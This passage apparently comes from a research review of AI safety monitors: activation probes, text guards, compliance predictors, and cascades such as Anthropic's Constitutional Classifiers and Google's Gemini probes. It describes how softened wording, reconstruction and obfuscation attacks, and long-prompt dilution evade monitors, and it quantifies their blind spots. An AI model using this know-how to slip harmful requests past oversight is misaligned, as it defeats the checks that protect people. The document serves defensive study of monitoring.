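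The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. Karne's thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. When Karne raised the thresholds to flag only 1%, the attention probe's ratio rose from 3.2 to 11.3. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

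### Stacking monitors

Running two monitors and flagging whatever either one flags catches more of the unlocked requests, but one monitor can do nearly as well if it is allowed a similar rate of false positives. WildGuard alone misses 177 of the 344 unlocked requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 162. Together they miss 108, but they also flag 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. If an operator allows gpt-oss-safeguard 2% false positives, it misses 112 on its own.

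To compare pairs fairly with single monitors, Karne raised both thresholds in each pair until it flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. Together, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard then missed 163 requests, one more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Of the 21 possible pairs, 18 did worse than the better of their two monitors alone, two did equally well, and one (the attention probe with Latent Guard) did slightly better.

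Stacking fails mainly because sharing the budget forces each monitor to use a stricter threshold, which loses more recall than the second monitor adds. Karne's explanation, that the monitors miss the same kind of request, is only partly right. If two monitors independently miss fractions a and b of the 344 requests, both should miss 344ab of them. At the stricter thresholds, this predicts 149 shared misses for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, close to the 163 that Karne observed. The observed number exceeds the prediction by at most 23 for any pair, and for several pairs the two are equal or nearly so. The misses within this group of requests are therefore almost independent. The monitors share a blind spot in the sense that all seven do much worse on the group as a whole than on blunt requests.

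*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found something similar for two probes at different depths of one network. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 above what the paper's null model predicted.

Another way to combine monitors helped in a few cases. Karne ranked each request against the harmless prompts on both monitors and averaged the ranks. Unlike an either-or rule, an average can take two moderately high scores into account. With this rule, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 133 requests, fewer than either alone, and the linear and attention probes missed 232, compared with 259 for the better of the two alone. Every pair that included Llama Guard 3 did badly because its poor rankings worsened the average.

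### Why softer wording gets past both

Karne scored how harmful each request looks in Gemma's activations, using the same direction as Latent Guard. Each score is the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary harmless prompts. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would flag any request that scores above 2.11.

| Wording | Number answered | Mean harm score, answered | Mean harm score, refused |
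|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 1.22 | 3.06 |
| Direct | 71 | 1.54 | 3.86 |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.52 | 4.90 |

On average, answered requests score below the line and refused requests score above it in every wording. For the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, the score fell by an average of 3.8 units between the blunt version and the softest version that the model answered. Their score on a similar direction for refusal fell by 5.7 units.

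This qualifies Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can answer a request its activations mark as harmful. In the model's activations, the requests it answered in Karne's work still register as more harmful than an average harmless prompt. But the signal is so weak that thousands of harmless prompts in a large deployment would register as just as harmful, so a monitor cannot use it to flag these requests without flagging those prompts too.

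The scores alone don't show that the drop in judged harm makes the model answer. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for this causal link, since they made models refuse harmless requests by adding a harm direction to the activations. Together, the two results suggest that softer wording makes the model judge a request as less harmful, so the model answers, and any monitor that uses the same score also rates the request as less harmful.

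Text guards have no access to the target model's activations, but they have the same weakness. Karne therefore examined the internals of Qwen3Guard and found that its own harm score also falls as the wording softens. To test whether wording drives the verdict, Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of half the requests. Adding this change to the activations for the other half makes the guard process each request as if it were worded more bluntly, while the text stays the same.

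The guard flagged 26% of the answered indirect requests without any change, 57% with a fifth of the average change, 91% with half, and 100% with the full change. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%, so the effect isn't simply due to disturbing the network.

Blunt wording of a harmful request might add information about harm, which would justify more flags. Karne tried to rule this out in two ways. With the harm direction removed, the change still raised the flag rate to 57% at half strength and 85% at full strength, while the harm score hardly moved. A change computed from indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless WildChat prompts raised the flag rate to 70% and 96%. Since the guard reacts this strongly to a direction learned from harmless text, it is treating bluntness itself as a sign of danger.

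The experiment covers one guard, which may also represent harm along directions that Karne did not remove. The indirect versions are also longer than the others (a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 and 32) and often include a pretext, so the change may reflect more than bluntness. The experiment is still better evidence than a comparison of scores, because the text of each request stayed fixed.

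Karne's monitors miss harmful requests that aren't phrased like typical malicious prompts, but earlier work found the opposite error, in which probes flagged harmless requests that were. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions, then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these altered prompts correctly. Paraphrasing some of them to change their structure raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%, because the probes had learned how malicious prompts are typically phrased.

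### Probes that copy the model's decision

A probe on the target model's activations can have a second source of error. It may be detecting the model's decision to refuse instead of harm in the request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open-weight models. (This is a different Mishra from the lead researcher of the seven-model comparison.)

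Their main test uses pairs of models that disagree. Take the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's probe separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and let π_BA be the same for B's probe and B's refusals. Then define

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both probes measured only the request, they would rank the prompts in the same order. Since A refused exactly the prompts that B answered, one AUROC would be as far above 0.5 as the other was below it, and Π would be zero. A positive Π means each probe follows its own model's decisions.

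For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the last token of the instruction, so the score at that position has little to do with the particular model's decision. At the last token before the reply, Π was 0.23. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting with a typical refusal word, which directly reflects the decision, gave 0.45. Karne's account, in which wording affects the model and the monitor separately, fits the first position. At the second, part of the reason the monitor misses requests the model answers is that its score reflects the model's decision to answer.

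The position where a probe reads also affects how much it catches. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar treated each model's refusals as a detector and set every probe to raise the same number of false alarms on a set of 2,248 reworded prompts. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read at the end of the instruction and 44% when it read just before the reply. Of the 38 probe versions, only those that followed the model's decision clearly beat the refusals.

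Part of that advantage comes from the researchers' method of counting refusals by searching each reply for set phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method labeled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help when the researchers had them checked. Most of the others were partial answers, cleaned-up answers or refusals that didn't use the set phrases. A probe that flags one of these prompts gets credit for catching something the model missed, even though the model gave no harmful help.

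The result is more encouraging for predicting compliance. On a separate set of 410 harmful prompts, Latent Guard's score just before the reply separated refused prompts from answered ones with a median AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was still 0.76 among prompts that the same share of other models had refused, where a predictor can't do well just by learning which requests models generally refuse. The activations therefore contain information about this model's decision beyond what other models' refusals provide, though both figures are uncertain because the labels came from phrase matching.

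### Training a guard on every wording

If a guard has learned that blunt wording means danger, training it on harmful requests in softer wording should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each training run, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts.

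The table compares the main versions. "Hard negatives" are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and these come from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The last column covers persuasion prompts from SORRY-Bench, which the guard never saw in training.

| Training data | Answered requests caught (%) | Harmless indirect prompts flagged (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged (%) | Persuasion prompts caught (%) |
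|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 12 |
| Harmful requests in original wording, with hard negatives | 4 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 58 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 36 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, with hard negatives | 91 | about 2 | 8.3 | 4 |

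A guard trained on harmful requests in all three wordings catches nearly all of them, but it also learns to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flags 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data removes most of these false positives and still raises recall on harmful requests that the model answers from the original guard's 24% to 89%. When the allowed false-positive rate is cut to a tenth of its usual value, this guard still catches 47% of those requests, about twice as many as the original guard catches at the usual rate.

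The main drawback of retraining is more false positives on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. The original guard flagged 0.4% of them and the retrained one flagged 9.4%. Training on the original requests alone gave a worse result, so the varied wordings don't seem to be responsible. Fine-tuning on harmful text appears to teach the guard to treat certain words as signs of harm, unless the training data also includes those words in harmless prompts.

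Hard negatives are the usual remedy for false alarms, but here those from OR-Bench reduced XSTest false alarms only slightly and lowered recall. Adding them to the original requests in training produced a guard that caught 4% of answered requests. Adding them to the varied wordings preserved recall on answered requests but cut recall on persuasion prompts from 36% to 4%. According to Karne, OR-Bench prompts tend to approach dangerous subjects indirectly, as persuasion attacks do, and because they are all labeled "safe", the guard learns to ignore that style.

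Karne added 450 better-matched harmless requests that contain harm words, each in all three wordings, and penalized the guard for changing its original scores on harmless text. False alarms on XSTest fell to 4.8%, with recall on answered requests at 88%. But recall on persuasion prompts fell to 23%, so an operator has to decide whether false alarms or missed persuasion prompts matter more.

The 89% recall on answered requests is probably optimistic for real use, because the same language model reworded the training and test requests and the guard may have learned that model's style. On a harder test, persuasion prompts from another source, this version of the guard still misses almost two-thirds. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests from 5% to 91%, but also raised its XSTest false alarms from 1.6% to 30%. Matched examples and the penalty brought the false alarms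 down to 13%. Karne did not try retraining the activation probes.

### What this means for a two-stage monitor

Karne did not test a compliance predictor, so the consequences for a two-stage monitor are inferred from these results. The first stage performs worst on the prompts the model complies with, and even an accurate second stage cannot make up for that.

Suppose we score two wordings of one request under SafeSwitch's product rule, using made-up numbers. The blunt wording might get an input score of 0.95 and a compliance score of 0.05, for a product of about 0.05. The indirect wording might raise the compliance score to 0.9 but lower the input score to 0.3, for a product of 0.27. Both products are below the 0.5 threshold, so the rule flags neither. Missing the blunt version is harmless because the model refuses it, but the model answers the indirect version.

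In Karne's figures for the indirect requests, the linear probe flags about 206 that the model refuses and 71 that it answers. Adding a perfect compliance predictor after the probe would remove all 206 redundant flags, but the monitor would still miss about 269 of the 340 answered requests.

Removing those flags doesn't allow a lower first-stage threshold. Only flags on harmless prompts count toward the false-positive budget, and a compliance predictor removes hardly any of those, as with SafeSwitch.

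The choice of input classifier therefore matters more than the compliance predictor for catching harmful replies. A text guard that reasons about a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, caught more than twice as many answered requests as any of the three monitors on Gemma's activations. A guard retrained on varied wordings might do better still. SafeSwitch reads both scores from the target model, and its input probe reads the end of the prompt. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar found that a supposed harm score read there can largely follow the model's decision to refuse. If that happens in SafeSwitch, multiplying the two scores counts the model's decision twice. Karne's linear probe, placed at the last token before the reply, caught only 17% of the indirect requests that the model answered.

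SafeSwitch's training data may partly protect it. The harmless rewrites in that data keep the sentence structure of the harmful requests, so some of the same styles probably appear under both labels, as in Karne's successful repair. SafeSwitch's results don't show whether this was enough, because its 74% recall on TrustLLM came with false alarms on almost 10% of ordinary instructions. At a similar false-positive rate of 10%, Karne's linear probe catches 69% of the requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, and at 1% it catches 22%.

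## Predicting compliance without access to the model's internals

Many companies use a language model through an interface that returns only text, so they can't run probes like SafeSwitch's on its activations. They can still estimate compliance from the wording of the prompt, the model's own predictions of whether it will comply, or the behavior of other models.

### Predicting refusals from the prompt alone

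Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained a classifier to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse a question, using only the question's text. They first labeled 1,706 ChatGPT replies by hand and used them to train a separate classifier that detects refusals in replies with 96.5% accuracy. They used this second classifier to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 Quora questions, many of which Quora considered "insincere", meaning that the asker wanted to shock or to state an opinion. They then trained the prompt classifier on those labels. On 985 questions whose replies they had labeled by hand, its predictions were correct 75.9% of the time.

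That is only a little better than always predicting compliance, which would have been right about 69% of the time. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, and the test set had about 400 sincere and 600 insincere questions. A simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 73.9%. Its strongest signs of refusal included "trump", "girls", "muslims" and "stupid", while "what are" signaled compliance. It had largely learned which subjects made ChatGPT more likely to refuse, the kind of shortcut Sadhu and colleagues found in their audit of compliance detectors.

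The labels are also noisy. Reuter and Schulze found that replies ranged continuously from compliance to refusal, so they sorted the replies into eight types and then reduced the types to two. Of the 646 replies that they counted as refusals, only 346 rejected the request outright. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 disputed something the question assumed, and 21 disavowed the answer and then gave it anyway. For safety monitoring, those 21 would have to count as compliance. In addition, if the refusal classifier was as accurate on the Quora questions as on the hand-labeled replies, about 350 of the 10,000 training labels were wrong.

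Cruder automatic labels can be much worse. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a detector that checks only the opening of a reply for refusals. In one round of tests, it agreed with a language-model judge on 30.6% of cases, because it missed refusals that redirect the user to something else.

### Asking the target model

An operator can also ask the target model whether it would refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tried this with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in several wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behavior correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

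Most of the test was easy, though. Two-thirds of the requests were in the three mildest of five harm levels, and the models refused only 0.3% of requests even at the third level. If they also answered everything at the first two levels and refused everything at the fifth, a rule that predicted refusal at the fourth and fifth levels and compliance at the rest would be right about 93% of the time.

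The fourth level ("likely harmful") is the more useful test, because the models refused 57% of those requests. Always predicting refusal would be wrong 43% of the time, while Sonnet 4 was wrong 20.7% of the time, so its predictions contain information about its decisions. But 60 of Sonnet 4's 63 errors over the whole test were predictions of a refusal that didn't happen. A two-stage monitor would have let those prompts through because the model was predicted to refuse them.

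Accuracy also depends on the counting rule. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, accuracy for GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%.

This method needs an extra call to the target model for every request, or at least for every request the input classifier flags. For the same money, the operator could generate and check the first words of the model's reply, which usually show whether it is complying.

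If the interface returns token probabilities, those for the first token of the reply may be enough to predict compliance. In *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying chat agents, Llama 3 8B gave "I", as in "I can't help with that", an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. These averages compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so they don't show whether the probability of "I" is lower for the harmful requests that the model answers.

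*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) asks the model follow-up questions and trains a linear classifier on the answers. The classifier often did as well as methods that read the model's activations, but it was mainly used to predict performance on benchmarks, and compliance may be harder to predict.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can predict its own behavior better than other models can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior did better than other models fine-tuned to predict it. It also describes a later analysis, which found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, with no additional advantage for predicting themselves. If the later analysis is right, a sufficiently similar model could predict compliance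 in place of the model itself.

### Letting a small model answer first

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Hongyu Cai and four colleagues use a much smaller model as a stand-in for the target. They assume that a jailbreak that works on a large model will often work on a small one too. A small model is cheap to run, so a monitor can let it reply first and check what it writes. The process has three steps:

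1. A draft model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 replies to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2 reads the prompt together with each draft and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If the draft model refuses, that also counts as a sign of harm.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe (at least four of the 20), the monitor refuses the prompt. Otherwise the target model replies, and no guard checks that reply.

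To test the assumption, Cai and colleagues ran automated jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests against three large models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium). They gave the resulting prompts to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Their transfer rate is the share of cases in which both the large and the small model gave an unsafe reply.

With a jailbreak method called GCG, the rate reached 88% for the best pair of models. With AutoDAN, the highest rate was 53%, and most pairs were below 20%. Two of the small models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M, failed much less often than an older model of similar size. Rates were higher for hacking and violence than for fraud and drugs. A case counts only if both models fail, so some of the low rates may only mean that the large model refused.

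Cai and colleagues argue that the monitor can work without a high transfer rate, as long as drafts for jailbreaks look different from drafts for harmless prompts. When they collected 20 drafts per prompt, nearly all drafts for harmless prompts were safe. For GCG prompts, the unsafe share ranged from 0% to 100%. With some pairs of models, many jailbreaks produced no unsafe drafts, and this monitor would miss them unless the draft model refused.

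An unsafe draft is also weak evidence that the target model would comply. In one of the paper's examples of transfer, the prompt asks for a bot that posts hate speech. The large model writes hateful text, while the small model rambles about how often the bot would try to kill the writer. The guard labels both outputs unsafe, even though the small model's output doesn't help with the request.

The monitor also treats a refusal by the draft model as a reason to block the prompt, whereas a compliance predictor would treat it as a sign that the target would refuse too. In a two-stage monitor, this system would therefore be an input classifier. The drafts give the guard more text in which to detect a harmful subject. To use the system as a compliance predictor, an operator would have to count the draft model's refusals separately and check how well they match the target's.

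### Misses, false alarms and delay

The paper reports that its method misses fewer jailbreaks than Llama Guard 2 applied to the prompt alone, with average reductions of 57% for GCG and 7.7% for AutoDAN. Both setups use the same guard, so the improvement must come from the drafts and from counting the draft model's refusals.

Surprisingly, the monitor missed 17% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when given the target model's actual reply. Cai and colleagues suggest that several drafts give a stronger signal than one reply, but their counting rule may be a better explanation. They count a miss whenever a guard doesn't flag a jailbreak prompt, even if the target refused it, so correctly labeling a refusal safe counts as a miss. Recall on only the prompts the target answered would be a fairer measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

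In the main results, the monitor is 98% accurate on harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only guard. That means a 2% false alarm rate, or about 20 false alarms among the 980 safe prompts in the running example. In the appendix, however, accuracy rises with the threshold and reaches only 95% at a threshold of 20%, so it should be no higher than 95% at the 15% threshold used in the main tests. That would mean at least 49 false alarms in the example. The test prompts were also ordinary instructions and did not include the alarming but harmless questions that cause trouble for other monitors.

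The monitor took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to detect a jailbreak, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard. Waiting for the target's full reply and then checking it took up to 334 seconds on Qwen1.5. Such slow generation makes the time saved look larger than it would be on a commercial service, and makes the delay added to harmless prompts look small, at 0.59% of the total time. Users would notice an extra second of waiting on a service that normally shows the first words within a second.

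The guard, which has 8 billion parameters and runs on all 20 drafts, accounts for most of the computation. An operator could probably reduce this by using fewer drafts. Changing the number between 5 and 35 had little effect on misses or false alarms, except under the strictest rule, where a single unsafe draft blocks the prompt.

### Predicting how often a model complies

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, aim to predict a new model's overall compliance rate, meaning the share of a set of test prompts it would answer, without sending it every prompt. They sent 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful, to 82 models from 24 providers and collected about 215,000 replies.

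They first turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For m test prompts, the distance between models i and j is

d(i, j) = √( (1/m) Σ ‖vᵢ(q) − vⱼ(q)‖² ),

where vᵢ(q) is the embedding of model i's reply to prompt q, and the sum runs over the m prompts. Two models are close if they reply to the same prompts in similar ways. Helm and colleagues use these distances to place every model on a map with eight dimensions, and then predict a new model's compliance rate from the known rates of models near it. The final estimate is

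α × (share of the m prompts that the new model answered) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map).

The weight α comes from the training data. It averages 0.17 with one test prompt, when the model's own record contains little information, and 0.84 with 50.

In one test, Helm and colleagues tried to identify the quarter of models with the highest compliance rates. Their estimate reached an AUPRC of 0.84 with 10 test prompts and 0.94 with 50 (2% of the full set), compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Compared with counting how many of the prompts the model answered, the map reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 with 10 and only 0.3 with 50. Even the best method was off by an average of 10.8 points with five prompts.

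These figures come from a judge that counts a reply as compliance unless it is nearly empty or contains one of 30 refusal phrases, so evasive or useless replies count too. A language-model judge gave lower compliance rates but ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.87).

A single compliance rate per model can't serve as the second stage of a monitor. Multiplying every input score by the same number leaves the ranking of the prompts unchanged, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. A separate rate for each category of harm would change the ranking by giving more weight to categories in which the model often complies. Helm and colleagues predict rates by category but don't use them to score individual prompts.

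They also tested a small Gemma model with 100 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's message. Its compliance rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A compliance predictor trained on a model's replies under one system prompt could therefore be badly wrong under another.

### Access, cost and updates

| Method | Access needed | Cost per request | When the provider updates the model |
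|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the prompt text | Thousands of the target's replies, for training | One run of a small classifier | The labels go out of date, and retraining needs new replies |
| Drafts from a small model | None to the target | 20 drafts and 20 guard checks | The score stays the same even if compliance changes |
| Comparison with other models | The target's replies to 10–50 test prompts, plus stored replies from other models | None after the initial test | The operator repeats the test |
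| Asking the target model | Ordinary use of the interface | One extra call to the target | The prediction comes from the new version, but its errors may change |

The draft-model monitor is the easiest to maintain because it never uses the target. For the same reason, it can't detect that a new version of the target has become more compliant. The comparison with other models can detect this with perhaps 50 calls, but it gives the operator only an overall compliance rate.

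Asking the model is the only one of these methods that adjusts automatically to a model update and still gives a prediction for each prompt. But the operator would have to recheck the threshold after an update, because the bias in the predictions can change between versions. Sonnet 4 predicted refusal too often, while Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly toward predicting compliance.

### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

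A stand-in is most useful if it complies with the same unsafe prompts as the target. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured how well the harmfulness of one model's replies to jailbreaks predicts whether another model will also reply harmfully. When two models' activations grouped harmless prompts in similar ways, one model's replies always predicted the other's well. For dissimilar models, the predictions ranged from good to poor.

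Part of this agreement may come from the prompts. If some jailbreaks work on nearly every model and others on almost none, any two models will agree to some extent, and a classifier trained on the prompts could learn the same pattern. To improve on that classifier, a stand-in has to predict the failures specific to the target.

In the seven-model comparison by Mishra and colleagues, 159 of 509 failures were confined to one model. A rough estimate from the study's counts is that when one model replied harmfully to a prompt, another model chosen at random did too 46% to 59% of the time. The rate of harmful replies across all prompts was under 4%, so a harmful reply from one model is a strong warning about the others. But a randomly chosen model used as a stand-in for the target would miss about half of the target's harmful replies, and about half of its own harmful replies would be false warnings.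 Taking several replies from the stand-in would catch more failures but also produce more false warnings.

A stand-in from the target's own family should do better, since related models share some failures. Measured behavior may be a better basis for choosing a stand-in than a shared provider. Helm and colleagues took defenses tuned for one model, each an example refusal placed before the prompt, and applied them to other models. Defenses from the model with the most similar replies cut compliance by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for defenses from a model by the same provider. When a language model judged compliance, the difference was less than one point.

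Differences in ability are harder to overcome. A model with 130 million parameters may not understand an encoded or complicated request that a large model answers easily, and more drafts won't help. Indirect wording could cause the same problem. Cai and colleagues tested only automated jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether drafts would expose the indirect requests that Karne's monitors missed.

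## Two-step monitors in deployed systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can read their own models' activations, so they could run a compliance predictor like SafeSwitch's. But most of the monitors they describe are cascades, in which a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. The second check judges more carefully whether the content is harmful, but doesn't predict from the prompt whether the model will comply. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, it can read the reply.

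### Anthropic: judging the prompt and reply together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the written rules Anthropic uses to generate their training examples. The original system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier that read the prompt and another that read only the reply, while the model was writing it.

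*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking text, such as across the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. An obfuscation attack disguises the reply. In the paper's example, a riddle gets the model to explain how to make hydrochloric acid while calling the ingredients "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The reply alone contains little that a classifier would flag.

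These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. The difference between the two attacks' scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that harm the answers less.

An "exchange classifier" first scores the prompt alone, then checks the reply alongside the prompt every few tokens. Pieces of a harmful request scattered through the prompt often come together in the reply, and code words are easier to recognize beside the prompt that defined them.

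Anthropic had red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for a single strategy that would get a model to answer eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could be due to chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

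### From a cheap classifier to a probe

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a model about a third of the classifier's size in front of it. The small model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger one. A flag from the small model only sends the exchange to the larger model, so the small model can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

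This system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone. Updating the larger classifier accounted for a threefold saving, and adding the first stage cut the remaining cost by less than half. The small model accounted for 77% of the final system's cost because it ran on everything.

The next version replaced the small model with a linear probe on the target model's activations. In the paper's example, a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

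Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. They then weight each position's training error by

exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a reply that later turns harmful, at almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty.

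Anthropic's method trains the probe not to forecast. If an opening leads to a harmful reply half the time, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening toward 50%, the kind of estimate a compliance predictor needs. Anthropic's method lets the score stay near zero until harmful content appears. Li and colleagues did the opposite with their monitor for unfinished replies, rewarding token scores that anticipate how a reply will continue.

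About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. This rate was nearly as low as the rate for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged harmless science questions more often.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either one alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging also helped some of Karne's pairs of monitors, so part of the gain here may come from the averaging itself.

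### What Anthropic's monitor costs in practice

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange as Claude generates the reply. If its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system makes its decision from

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic tested a two-step monitor in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The monitor scored real traffic without acting on the scores. Its first step, a probe, sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second step, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

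The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the original pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Production queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

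The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the original pair.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. In their table, the older design's rate is only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems have lower rates than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report how many of the flagged queries were harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic affected by false alarms.

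The evidence for better security is encouraging but rests on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the original system's rate, we would expect between three and four in that many attempts. Despite more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model.

The refusal rate is far below SafeSwitch's false-alarm rate of nearly 10% on ordinary instructions, but SafeSwitch is meant to detect many kinds of harm, from insults to financial advice. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect a few kinds of weapons help, which ordinary users seldom ask for, so a low rate is probably much easier to achieve.

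### Google: finding an attack in a very long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes from Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The harmless test prompts include one about how hackers exploited a software flaw to breach the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

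The main problem was prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Their long test prompts surround a request with whole codebases, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. If an attack takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, those tokens carry only 0.02% of the weight in the average, and the rest of the prompt outweighs them. Even in an attention probe, many unimportant tokens can dilute the result.

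Taking the highest score instead of an average prevents this dilution. But it also raises false alarms, as Doda found, and a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to score some harmless passage too high.

As a compromise, the researchers chose to compute an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and keep the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents text outside the stretch from diluting the signal.

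The table shows error rates in percent for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The narrative attacks are harmful requests that another model embedded in stories.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 47.6 |
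| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 35.5 |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 20.7 |

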